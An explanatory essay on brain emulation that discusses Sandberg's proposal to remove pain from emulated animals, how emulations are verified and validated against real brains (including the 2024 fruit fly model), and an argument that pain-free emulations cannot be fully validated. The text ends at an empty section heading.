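# Removing Pain from Brain Emulations and Testing Whether They Remain Faithful Copies

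## What brain emulations are and why pain would be switched off in them

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the behaviour of a particular brain by copying how its nerve cells connect and how each responds to its inputs. The brain may be a worm's, a fly's, a mouse's or, one day, a person's. Neuroscientists want such copies so they can watch perception or memory arise in circuits they can stop, inspect and alter, and clinicians hope to test treatments on them faster than on living patients. A copy accurate enough for these uses may also be able to suffer. To prevent this, Anders Sandberg, a philosopher and computational neuroscientist then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, has suggested giving emulated animals simulated painkillers or building them without pain systems. But researchers judge an emulation by comparing it with the animal it copies, and pain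 affects how animals behave, so removing pain from an emulation may make it a less accurate copy.

### Copying mechanisms and copying outputs

Emulation is a narrower term than simulation, though people often use them interchangeably. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes them as Sandberg and Bostrom did in a 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation produces, by any means, the same outputs as the original system when given the same inputs and starting state. An emulation must also run the same internal causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", so that it behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons.

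Their example is a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can learn the diarist's style and opinions well enough to imitate them convincingly. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, the diary model might complain of toothache because such complaints are common in the text, whereas an emulation would complain because the counterparts of the diarist's pain circuits had become active. Only the emulation's complaint gives much reason to wonder whether the system is in pain.

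In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) describes the goal as a running model with an internal causal structure "essentially the same as the original brain". Nobody yet knows how detailed the copy must be to achieve this. Zanichelli and colleagues list features that might need copying besides neurons and their connections, including hormones, glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the shapes of single molecules. They rate models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included and the model's ability to rewire itself, and they call a model that meets a certain minimum a "minimal brain emulation". They treat faithfulness as a separate, quantitative matter, so a model can reach that minimum and still be a poor copy.

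### From a living brain to a running model

Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can in the living animal, using electrodes or fluorescent indicators viewed under a microscope. They also switch selected neurons on or off with light to see how the others respond. They need these recordings to set the model's parameters and later to check the finished model.

Technicians scan the brain after death. They preserve it chemically, remove it, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces every neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain. Correcting the first complete connectome of a fly took 33 person-years, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*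 (2026).

Simulation turns the diagram into a running model. Each neuron becomes a set of equations, which can range from a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold to a detailed model of its ion channels. Modellers then adjust the free parameters until the activity resembles the recordings. The last step is embodiment, in which a simulated or robotic body feeds sensory signals to the model and the model's motor signals move the body. Testing how an emulated mouse responds to a tail pinch, for example, requires an emulated tail. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, which reports a talk by Sandberg, explains that a brain builds its picture of the world from the senses, so it could not function properly without a body and surroundings.

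Scanning destroys the brain, so the original is dead before its copy runs. For a human, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the procedure would be equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. For a mouse, the difficulty is more practical, because researchers can't pinch the animal after the scan to see how it reacts. They must have recorded its reaction beforehand or use data from other mice.

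### Where emulation stands in late 2026

By early October 2026, nobody had emulated a mammal's brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed the field in September 2025, work on mice and humans was still at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped down to its synapses, the contacts between neurons, was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. In a similar volume of human cortex, researchers had fully corrected the maps of 104 neurons. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, the best recordings of single neurons covered only about half the nervous system at once.

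Work on flies is further along. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of a complete fruit fly brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the emulation has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and that it drives a fly body in the physics simulator MuJoCo, producing several behaviours. The company wants to do the same for a mouse, with 70 million neurons, within two years. The fly brain model was mostly not new, as Eon's published code builds on one that Philip Shiu and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. The new part was the link between brain and body. Eon had not released it when The Decoder reported the claim, so outsiders could not check how much of the behaviour came from the copied wiring and how much from whatever translated its signals into movement.

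In the same year, the Janelia research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, with support from Google, released a connectome of the male fruit fly's entire central nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted it among the finished reconstructions in 2025. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's rough equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body through the fly's own wiring. Members of the public soon had virtual flies playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, running Doom and trading cryptocurrency, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing a virtual fly.

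Mineault answers that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. His reasons for the first claim are strong. Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly acknowledged overtraining it on a single track. The fly plays that track without much use of its visual input and cannot handle others. Other projects train a flexible controller on top of the connectome, which makes the connectome irrelevant.

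The wiring diagram also leaves a great deal out. It amounts to a table whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, sometimes with a sign for excitation or inhibition. The exact strength of a synapse is missing, as are its delay and the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. Modellers fit these values, borrow them from the literature or guess. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same threshold and the same time constant, and they set the strength of each connection to

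$$w_{ij} = c\,A_{ij},$$

with a single constant $c$ for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error. It is surprising how far this goes: fly models of this kind have predicted the roles of circuits in feeding and grooming. But a brain in which all neurons are alike is a long way from Sandberg's "essentially the same". Neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole groups of neurons respond, is another gap, and Zanichelli and colleagues find that models still largely omit it. For pain this is a serious omission. The body's own opioids are neuromodulators and morphine acts on the same receptors, so a model without that chemistry has nothing for a simulated dose of morphine to act on.

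Mineault's claim about consciousness is harder to support in this way. The missing details make the virtual flies poor copies of flies, but whether a poor copy could feel anything depends on what feeling requires, and there is no agreement on that.

### Nociception, pain and suffering

Nociception is the detection and signalling of damaging or potentially damaging stimuli, whether or not anything is felt. Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually accompanies it, though the two do not match one to one. An older definition from the International Association for the Study of Pain called pain "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage. A commenter quotes it in *Ethics of brain emulation*, a LessWrong discussion of a draft of Sandberg's paper. Pain has a sensory side, which is where it hurts and how strongly, and an affective side, which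 is how bad it is. NeuroBriefs (2026), a neuroscience blog, links the sensory side to the somatosensory cortex and the affective side to the anterior cingulate cortex, with the caveat that this division is imperfect. Pains differ enormously in their sensory character, from throbbing to stinging, but Julius (2006) observes in *Toward Better Pain Control* that people who endure pain of any kind want it to stop.

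Suffering is broader than pain, and philosophers disagree about what it is. Kious, in *How Much Does Suffering Matter?*, examines the view that it is distress in response to a threat to something one cares about. Rival theories link it to certain feelings. *Why we should be experientialists about suffering* defends the position that suffering, whatever else it is, must be experienced.

Suppose a pianist touches a hot oven shelf the night before a concert. Receptors in her skin signal the heat, and a spinal reflex starts to pull her hand away before she feels anything. So far there is only nociception. Then she feels pain, which includes both the burning in two fingertips and how awful it feels. She takes a tablet and the pain fades, but she still suffers, lying awake afraid that she will not be able to play.

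### Sandberg's precaution

Sandberg argued in the 2014 paper that if it is cruel to pinch the tail of a biological mouse, the same cruel impulse is present in pinching the simulated tail of an emulated one. This argument is about the person who pinches, so it would hold even if the emulation felt nothing. His argument for protecting the emulated mouse for its own sake rests on uncertainty. He told Live Science that people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer and that there is no easy way to prove it, so the sensible course is "better safe than sorry". BioEdge (2026) quotes his recommendation to assume that any emulated system "could have the same mental properties as the original ...". Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* quotes the rule that follows, which is to treat an emulation "as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing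 evidence".

The rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat the emulation worse than the animal. It gives the emulation only the protection the animal gets, which is currently very little for a worm or an insect because laboratory standards place few restrictions on work with invertebrates. The rule would start to constrain researchers in practice when they emulate a mouse.

Philosophers disagree about whether a brain emulation could be conscious. Chomanski (2022) compares two of their arguments in *Sims and Vulnerability*. Tyler Bancroft argues that consciousness is a product of the brain, and that brain cells are physical systems which mathematics can describe to any precision. He concludes that we must take seriously the possibility that a computed brain would be conscious. Eric Mandelbaum replies that consciousness may depend on the particular hardware, such as how neurons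 convert information between electrical and chemical form. If he is right, an emulation that copied whole neurons but ignored their inner workings might squeal like a mouse and feel nothing, and there would be no reason to remove its pain system. Sandberg thinks the question will stay open until somebody builds a human emulation and asks it whether it is in pain. A mouse cannot answer, and Chomanski thinks consciousness may be even harder to establish in animal emulations than in humanlike ones. Sandberg's rule applies as long as nobody can rule out Bancroft's conclusion.

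Ars Technica's reporter asked what would count as evidence that an emulation isn't conscious. Sandberg said that internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest that the model "is not close at all". Something like an epileptic seizure might also point to an absence of consciousness, he said, although by then the model would be getting close enough to worry about. On these grounds, it is fair to doubt that the fly models, whose neurons are identical, can feel. But each success in matching an animal's activity removes one of the reasons for doubt.

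Sandberg would let research on emulations that might feel continue, whereas the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to stop research on artificial consciousness in general. Sandberg told Live Science that avoiding pain might mean giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or "leaving out pain systems from the simulations". The painkillers would act on a complete emulation, while the second option produces an emulation that never had a pain system, so their side effects may differ. Sandberg expects virtual painkillers to work much better than real ones, because a programmer can omit the signals that correspond to pain. Animal research offers a precedent in its "three Rs" of replacement, reduction and refinement, the last of which includes giving analgesics to laboratory animals. *The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests that something similar might guide research on digital creatures, but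 cautions that their minds may differ from animal minds in many ways. Preventing pain also serves one purpose of animal emulation, which is to escape the ethical problems of experiments on living animals, since those problems would remain if an emulated mouse suffered as much as a real one.

Ars Technica's reporter pointed out that the remedy assumes pain is an animal's only source of suffering. Sandberg also worries about monotonous surroundings and about emulations damaged by flawed scans, and his draft, as quoted by LessWrong commenters, concedes that "we do not (yet) have a good understanding of what suffering is". A laboratory could disable every known pain pathway and the emulated mouse could still be terrified, much as the pianist's tablet left her fear untouched. Removing pain therefore lowers the risk of suffering, but nobody can say by how much. The loss of fidelity is easier to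 study, because researchers can at least compare the altered emulation with a mouse.

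## How an emulation is checked against the original brain

An emulated mouse can behave unlike a living one because the software solves the model's equations inaccurately or because the equations describe mice inaccurately. Engineers check for these faults separately. Verification checks whether the software solves the equations correctly. Validation checks whether the equations represent the real system well enough for a stated purpose, and only this step requires measurements from an animal.

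### Software errors and modelling errors

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes several ways an emulation's arithmetic can go wrong. Both authors work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation. A computer cannot calculate a neuron's voltage continuously, so it does so in small time steps, and modellers often choose the step size by rule of thumb. Halving the step size typically doubles the computation.

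Suppose a disturbance in a neuron's voltage decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. According to the equation, 36.8% of the disturbance remains after 20 milliseconds. The simplest numerical method treats the rate of change as constant within each time step. It gives 35.8% with 1-millisecond steps but 25% with 10-millisecond steps. If the steps are longer than 40 milliseconds, the computed voltage swings above and below its resting value by growing amounts, although the equation describes a smooth return to rest.

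In a large network, such errors can look like biological effects. Linssen and Koene warn that simulated neurons can fire in synchrony if the time step is too long, an artefact that gradually disappears as the step gets shorter. Someone comparing the model with recordings from an animal might mistake the synchrony for a wiring error or a seizure. To check, they can run the same model again with shorter steps or more precise numbers. If the synchrony goes away, the software caused it.

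### Matching old data, new data and mechanisms

A model that passes verification may still be a bad model of a mouse. In the 1970s the systems theorist Bernard Zeigler distinguished three degrees of validity. A model has replicative validity if it matches data already collected from the real system, and predictive validity if it matches data collected only afterwards. It has structural validity if it also produces its behaviour in the same way as the real system. An emulation must be structurally valid by definition. The language model trained on a diary has replicative validity but not structural validity.

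Zeigler tied every claim of validity to an experimental frame, the conditions under which the model's makers claim it holds. The frame specifies the system's inputs, what researchers measure and under what circumstances. For an emulated mouse, it might be a healthy adult looking at moving stripes, with firing in the visual cortex and running speed as the measurements. Matching the real mouse under those conditions gives little reason to trust the emulation's reaction to an injured paw. Linssen and Koene make a similar point about a model's "application range", outside which its predictions may or may not be useful. However, they expect mechanistic models to work better in new situations than statistical ones. A weather model that simulates air currents should predict unusual weather better than one that extrapolates from last week's temperatures.

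Brain modellers often fit a model to part of a recording and then test how well it predicts the rest, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe. This catches a model that has merely memorised its data. But the withheld part usually comes from the same animals in the same apparatus, so the test does not show whether the model predicts well under other conditions. Stimulating or silencing neurons is a harder test, because it puts the brain into states it might never have entered during the recording.

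### Fidelity as a list of gaps

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as the degree of correspondence between the characteristics of the real person and those of the emulation, and they propose to measure it with a profile of scores on many tests. One can write this down simply. Let $O_k$ be the original's score on test $k$ and $E_k$ the emulation's. The gap is

$$d_k = E_k - O_k,$$

and the emulation passes if $|d_k| \le \varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is a tolerance that the researchers fix before they run the test. If they waited until afterwards, they could declare whatever gap they found acceptable. A reasonable starting point is how much the original varies. A mouse does not run a maze identically on two days, and no emulation can be expected to resemble the mouse more closely than the mouse resembles itself.

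The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Test | Original | Emulation | Gap | Tolerance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Firing rate in visual cortex (spikes per second) | 5.0 | 5.4 | +0.4 | 0.5 |
| Errors in a maze | 6 | 7 | +1 | 2 |
| Odours recognised after a day (out of 10) | 8 | 7 | −1 | 2 |
| Seconds before pulling the tail from hot water | 4 | 10 | +6 | 1 |

This emulation passes three out of four tests. Calling it "75% faithful" would hide that it hardly reacts to heat. That flaw might not matter to someone studying mazes, but it would make the emulation useless for testing painkillers. Linssen and Koene consider combining tests into an overall score, but they concede that it is hard to define.

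### A battery of tests for an emulated person

Linssen and Koene suggest starting with tests of the network's activity. The simplest measure is how often each neuron fires, but a neuron that fires every tenth of a second has the same average rate as one that fires two bursts of five spikes each second. To tell them apart, researchers compare the distribution of the intervals between spikes. Two networks can match in these intervals too and still differ in which neurons fire together, so the tests also include correlations between neurons. Further measures look for patterns of spikes that recur across many cells, for rhythms that synchronize groups of cells, and for the complexity of the network's response to a stimulus. All of these can be hard to interpret because nobody can yet say in general what a pattern of spikes means, so a mismatch might reflect a lost memory or nothing important.

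The cognitive and behavioural tests mostly come from clinical psychology. Mazes test navigation. The N-back task tests working memory by showing a person a sequence of letters and asking them to respond whenever the current letter matches the one N places earlier. The Stroop test presents the word "red" in green ink and asks for the colour of the ink, so the person has to suppress the habit of reading. Other tests cover language, dexterity, planning and social understanding. Scores are based on errors, reaction times or self-reports, depending on the test. Linssen and Koene would add questions about personal memories and tests of the person's professional skills. These seem indispensable for checking an emulation of a particular person, since an emulation of somebody else's brain could do well on all the other tests.

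The scores are for comparing the emulation with the original, so a high score is not good in itself. If the original was dyslexic, Linssen and Koene expect the emulation to be dyslexic too. If the emulation read fluently, its large gain on the reading test would count against its fidelity as much as an equally large loss. They accept that some people may want enhancements, but an enhancement is a change to the copy. By the same reasoning, if an emulated mouse runs a maze faster because its arthritic hip no longer hurts, the improvement must also count against its fidelity.

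None of the tests Linssen and Koene name measures pain. They discuss pain mainly as something a blackmailer's computer virus might inflict on an emulated person. A profile can show a gap only where someone has included a test, and they acknowledge that leaving out some biological processes could have effects that are very hard to detect in behaviour without specific testing.

They consider even a comprehensive battery of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". There is no standard battery, and nobody knows which tests are indispensable, which duplicate each other or what scores would be good enough. The answers will depend partly on what people value, and they will change as the science does. Waking up without a biological body would probably change a person's needs and goals, so a human emulation might answer a personality questionnaire differently even if the copy was perfect. Linssen and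 Koene therefore suggest giving the tests immediately after the upload. Researchers testing an emulated mouse couldn't use self-report or language, so they would have to rely on neural activity and behaviour.

### The fly model against living flies

The best-tested model of a whole brain so far is the fly model from 2024 that Eon Systems later connected to a virtual body. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, give each neuron $i$ a voltage $v_i$ and an input $g_i$, which follow

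$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T_{\text{mbr}}}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}.$$

The voltage $v_i$ moves towards its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$ plus the neuron's input $g_i$, which fades over time. The constants $T_{\text{mbr}}$ and $\tau$ set how quickly these changes happen. Whenever neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ changes by $w_{ij}$, the strength of the connection from $j$ to $i$, which is positive for excitation and negative for inhibition. If $v_i$ reaches the threshold, neuron $i$ fires and its voltage resets. No neuron fires spontaneously, so the simulated brain has no activity until an experimenter activates some neurons.

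The main tests concern feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube through which it eats, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, and MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. This is a good control because it shows that the response depends on the fly's actual wiring, and that a network with the same overall mix of strong and weak connections rarely produces it.

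They next tested which other neurons could make the proboscis move. They activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model, and did the same in living flies that were genetically modified so that light would switch on a chosen type. MN9 fired in the model for 11 types, and 10 of these made the living flies extend the proboscis. MN9 stayed silent for the other 95 types, predicting no extension, and this prediction was wrong for 4 of them.

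Some press accounts give the model's accuracy as 91% and others as 95%. The higher figure probably comes from this screen, in which 101 of 106 predictions were right. It overstates the model's skill, because only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis in living flies, and guessing "no" every time would have scored 87%. More informatively, the model found 10 of the 14 and raised only one false alarm. The 91% figure covers all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test. They report that accuracy falls to 84% when the screen is excluded.

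Silencing neurons tests whether the animal needs them. The model predicted that silencing each of six types of neuron would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water, and this happened in living flies for five of the six. It predicted no such effect for another five types that respond to water in the model, and four of those predictions held.

The most impressive result concerns taste neurons named after a receptor, Ir94e. Earlier work had suggested that they help attract flies to weakly salty food, but in the model, activating them suppressed MN9. When Shiu and colleagues then activated these neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to a weak sugar solution. Strong sugar overcame the effect, as in the model, whereas bitter-sensing neurons blocked the response even to strong sugar. This is predictive validity in Zeigler's sense, because the result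 was not known beforehand and the model could not have been fitted to it.

The model's failures are just as useful. Activating a neuron called Phantom makes living flies extend the proboscis, but it does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits a third neuron that drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by quieting Scapula, which lets the third neuron fire. In the model Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it has no effect. The model also failed to show the importance of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to communicate through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. Disrupting a gene needed to process neuropeptides in Usnea alone made flies behave as if Usnea had been silenced. The researchers expect the model to do badly wherever inhibition is constantly active or neuromodulation is extensive. A mouse model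 of this kind that left out the body's opioids would probably simulate pain inaccurately even before anyone tried to remove it.

The 91% is the share of correct predictions, mostly about whether some neuron matters, in circuits for feeding and for grooming the antennae. It does not measure how much of the fly the model reproduces. Shiu and colleagues think the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, so it might do poorly against a profile that sets tolerances for firing rates. They also tested the model against experiments on flies other than the one that supplied its wiring. Linssen and Koene allow comparison with a typical brain as well as with an individual one. Using a typical brain is fair for flies, since Mineault notes that their wiring is very similar from one fly to the next. He adds that learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. A laboratory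 mouse that once had a bad experience with a particular cage may differ from other mice in ways that only its own records would show.

Other researchers have since extended the work. Shiu and colleagues mention that another group activated sugar-sensing and locomotion neurons together in the model to identify neurons that regulate walking. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a new map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that adds the fly's connections with its body. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the map, called the earlier ones "kind of a brain in a vat". *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) also goes beyond the brain, using an untrained network that includes the nerve cord.

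### What the wiring leaves undetermined

A connectome does not determine what a brain will do. *Connectomes*, a review of how neuroscientists use these wiring maps, calls a simulation built from one "a twin of the wiring" that runs in a single state under assumed dynamics. The review also argues that models like Shiu's can make predictions about populations of neurons but not about single cells.

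In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) trained an artificial "student" network to reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network, which stood for the real brain. The two networks had the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, as they would if a modeller knew the wiring and had to guess the rest. They found that the connectome is often not enough to determine the dynamics, even for networks that perform a specific task.

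For example, two neurons might excite each other so that, at each step, the activity of each equals the other's previous activity multiplied by a gain $g$. Both start at 10. If $g$ is 0.5, the activity goes 10, 5, 2.5 and dies out. If $g$ is 1, it stays at 10, and the pair could serve as a simple memory. If $g$ is 1.5, it grows without limit. The wiring diagram is the same in all three cases because it doesn't record $g$.

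But recording one of the neurons for a few steps would reveal the gain and so determine what the other does. Something similar can work in larger networks. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical Neural Activities*, summarizing this theoretical work, states that recordings from a small subset of neurons can single out the right dynamics from the many that a wiring diagram allows. Knowing what a circuit is for can also help. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined the wiring of the fly's visual system with a task it performs, detecting motion. Their predictions agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies.

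These results are encouraging for vision, where the task is fairly clear and researchers can record the neurons. They may carry over less well to circuits that depend on chemical signals. Shiu and colleagues cite studies of the worm *C. elegans* showing that anatomical connections alone do not predict well how activity spreads, partly because some signals travel outside the synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues add that passive recordings are often consistent with more than one set of model parameters, so modellers also need to know what happens when neurons are switched on or off. Recordings paired with a wiring diagram from the same individual are very rare.

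### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

If many different mechanisms can produce the same activity, even more can produce the same behaviour. For example, *The digital sphinx*, a study published in eLife in August 2026, produced realistic fly walking in a simulation that used a worm's connectome to control a fly's body.

A worm's nervous system evolved to bend a long, soft, legless body, so its wiring can hardly contain instructions for coordinating six jointed limbs. The sphinx's ability to walk must have come mainly from whatever the researchers fitted between the worm's neurons and the fly's joints. A viewer who saw only the walking could not know this. The sphinx has some replicative validity as a model of how flies walk, but no structural validity as a copy of a fly's brain.

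A model with the right animal's wiring can mislead in the same way if a trained controller produces most of its behavior, and outsiders could not rule this out for Eon's virtual fly. According to the subtitle of *The cyborg fly* (2026), "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins". If this is right, a reflex may reveal more about the copied wiring than a coordinated gait, which depends more on added parts.

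The more varied the behaviours an emulation matches, and the less its modellers fitted it to each one, the stronger the evidence that its mechanism is right. This gives some support to the objection that the sphinx is a problem only for narrow tests, because no impostor could match a fly in everything it does. But laboratories can run only finitely many tests, and the controller can be trained on whichever behaviours they choose.

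Researchers can test an emulation better by intervening inside it. Shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, would show whether the walking depended on the wiring at all. Silencing matching neurons in the model and in living animals is a stricter test, because a controller that had only learned to imitate walking would not be expected to stumble in the same way. Suppose an emulated mouse licks its paw after a pinch. A fitted controller might also produce that behavior. But if the licking stops when researchers silence the emulated counterparts of the neurons that carry pain signals, and living mice also stop licking when those neurons are silenced, there is good reason to think the copied circuit causes the emulation's licking.

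## The argument that a pain-free emulation cannot be validated

In his 2014 paper, Sandberg asked whether emulations can suffer and how we know whether they are accurate enough to be worthwhile scientific tools. *Can software suffer?*, his publisher's announcement of the paper, presents these as separate questions. His precaution of removing an emulation's pain in case it can suffer connects them, because researchers may then no longer be able to find out how accurate the emulation is.

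Nobody seems to have set out this objection in full, but one can reconstruct it from claims that several authors make separately:

1. To validate an emulation, researchers compare it with the original.
2. Pain affects the original's behaviour and physiology.
3. A pain-free modification, meaning any change to the emulation, its inputs or its simulated chemistry intended to prevent pain, removes those effects from the emulation.
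4. If the modified emulation then differs from the original, the cause may be the modification or an error in the copy, and the comparison cannot reveal which.
5. If the modified emulation passes its tests, this does not show that it would be faithful with pain switched on.

Premise 1 describes what modellers already do. Zanichelli and colleagues treat any discrepancy between a model's activity or behaviour and the original's as a sign of a gap in the model, such as missing structural detail, too little functional data or a poor modelling choice. Removing pain causes a different kind of discrepancy, which researchers introduce on purpose.

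Premise 4 is a case of the Duhem problem in the philosophy of science. Jebeile and Barberousse (2016), in *Empirical agreement in model validation*, explain that comparing a model with data tests the whole model at once. If the output is wrong, the modeller usually can't test the parts one at a time to find the faulty one. If the output is right, it is hard to tell whether the model's main hypotheses are correct or somebody adjusted the model until it fitted the data.

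Losing a biological body raises a similar difficulty. Linssen and Koene expect the resulting changes in an uploaded person to "confound the basis of comparison", so they suggest testing immediately after the upload. This would not help with pain, because removing pain affects the emulation from the moment it starts.

### A mouse on an unpleasant floor

Suppose a mouse has to cross a floor that hurts its feet slightly, and it turns back on 40% of trials. Its pain-free emulation turns back on 10%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Let $O$ be the original's rate and $E$ the emulation's, and let $U$ be the rate at which the emulation would turn back with pain switched on. Then

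$$E - O = \underbrace{(E - U)}_{\text{modification}} + \underbrace{(U - O)}_{\text{copying error}} = -30.$$

The researchers know the total, but they have never run the emulation with pain on, so they don't know $U$. Many values would fit.

| Emulation's rate with pain on ($U$) | Effect of the modification (points) | Copying error (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 40% | −30 | 0 |
| 30% | −20 | −10 |
| 10% | 0 | −30 |
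| 60% | −50 | +20 |

If $U$ is 40%, the copy is accurate on this test, and the modified emulation turns back less often only because the floor no longer hurts. If $U$ is 10%, the scan may have missed the neurons that carry pain signals from the feet, so the modification had nothing to remove. The modified emulations in these two cases behave identically on the floor, but only the first would behave like the original if the researchers restored its pain. If $U$ is 60%, the emulation overreacts to pain, and the modification hides this error.

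Even if the researchers assume that removing pain never makes a mouse turn back more often, $U$ could lie anywhere from 10% to 100%, so the copying error could be anywhere from −30 to +60 points. With more trials, they could measure the gap more precisely, but they still wouldn't know how to divide it.

The same ambiguity affects Sandberg's suggestion to Ars Technica that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would be a sign of missing consciousness. On the painful floor, even a perfect copy would show unusual activity if a modification had blocked its pain signals. Researchers who forgot this might mistake a perfect copy for a poor one and decide that it needed no protection.

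Now suppose the pain-free emulation turns back in 40% of trials, exactly like the original. The effects of the modification and the copying error now add up to zero, but each could still be large. For example, the copy might be too timid and turn back from any unfamiliar surface. If its timidity adds 30 percentage points and the loss of pain subtracts 30, it would turn back in 70% of trials with pain switched on.

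Modellers could easily produce such a coincidence by accident. Jebeile and Barberousse describe calibration as tuning a model's numerical constants to fit the data better, and note that modellers also add terms to compensate for features they left out. A team that calibrates a pain-free emulation against mice that felt pain may do both at once. If pain can no longer turn the emulated mouse back, the fitting procedure will strengthen whatever else can turn it back, such as its timidity.

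A perfect match should also worry the researchers if they have good reason to think that pain causes some of the original's turning back. An accurate copy without pain should then score below 40%. A score of 40% suggests that an error is raising the score, or that the modification has failed and the emulation still finds the floor painful.

The researchers could divide the gap by measuring $U$, but that means putting the emulation on the floor with its pain switched on, which they wanted to avoid. They could instead give living mice pain relief to see how often an accurate pain-free copy should turn back, but this would not show whether they had copied the disabled pain circuits correctly. Premise 4 is therefore true of a single comparison, but a combination of experiments might still separate the causes. Jebeile and Barberousse say only that modellers "usually" cannot isolate a fault, and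 that the problem is worse for some kinds of model than for others. An emulation has an advantage here because the researchers know exactly what they changed.

### From pain off to pain on

Premise 5 is about extrapolation. *Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) discusses the philosopher Wendy Parker's use of severe tests, an idea from the philosophy of experiment. A test of a hypothesis is severe if the simulation would have been unlikely to give the result it did if the hypothesis were false. Here the hypothesis is that the emulation would be faithful with pain enabled. An emulation with badly scrambled pain circuits could pass every test run with those circuits disabled, so these tests do not severely test the hypothesis.

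Parker complains that much evaluation of simulations is "little more than side-by-side comparison of simulation output and observational data". She wants modellers to work out which errors typically arise and check for each one. In an emulated mouse, these errors might include missing pain fibres and misplaced opioid receptors, and a test run with pain turned off could easily miss both.

Passing tests with pain off is still some evidence that an emulation's pain circuits are accurate. The same microscope and tracing software produced its visual circuits and its pain circuits, so an emulated mouse that sees and walks normally is more likely to have accurate pain circuits than one that keeps falling over. This evidence is weaker for things that pain depends on but vision mostly doesn't, such as the body's own opioids. Premise 5 also matters little to someone who only wants to know how a comfortable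 mouse sees moving stripes.

### Three possible conclusions

The premises can support three conclusions of very different strength. The strong conclusion is that nobody can validate a pain-free emulation for any purpose. The middle conclusion is that researchers can validate one as a copy of a normal animal, except where the animal's behaviour depends on pain. The weak conclusion is that they can validate it for whatever they need, but only with additional experiments, at additional cost. All three need premise 3, that the modification removes at least some of pain's effects, but they differ in what they require of the other premises.

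| Conclusion | Acceptable original (premise 1) | Tests that pain affects (premise 2) | Separating modification from error (premise 4) | Premise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unmodified only | All | Impossible with any evidence | Not sufficient |
| Middle | Modified or unmodified | Some | Need not be impossible | Needed |
| Weak | Modified or unmodified | Some | Impossible by simple comparison alone | Not needed |

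The strong conclusion requires pain to affect every test, since any unaffected test would allow a fair comparison between the emulation and the original. It also requires that no outside evidence could show how much of a difference in results comes from removing pain and how much from copying errors, or reveal a copying error when the results match. If either requirement fails, premise 5 is not enough to support the conclusion, because many uses of an emulation never involve switching its pain on.

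The middle conclusion depends mainly on premise 5. A pain-free mouse never shows how it would react to a painful floor, and its success in a maze isn't enough to predict that reaction. The weak conclusion requires only that a simple comparison be ambiguous on some tests, so that researchers have to do more than compare. People who accept the middle conclusion disagree with those who accept only the weak one about whether anything can replace a run with pain switched on.

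### Whether the original must be unmodified

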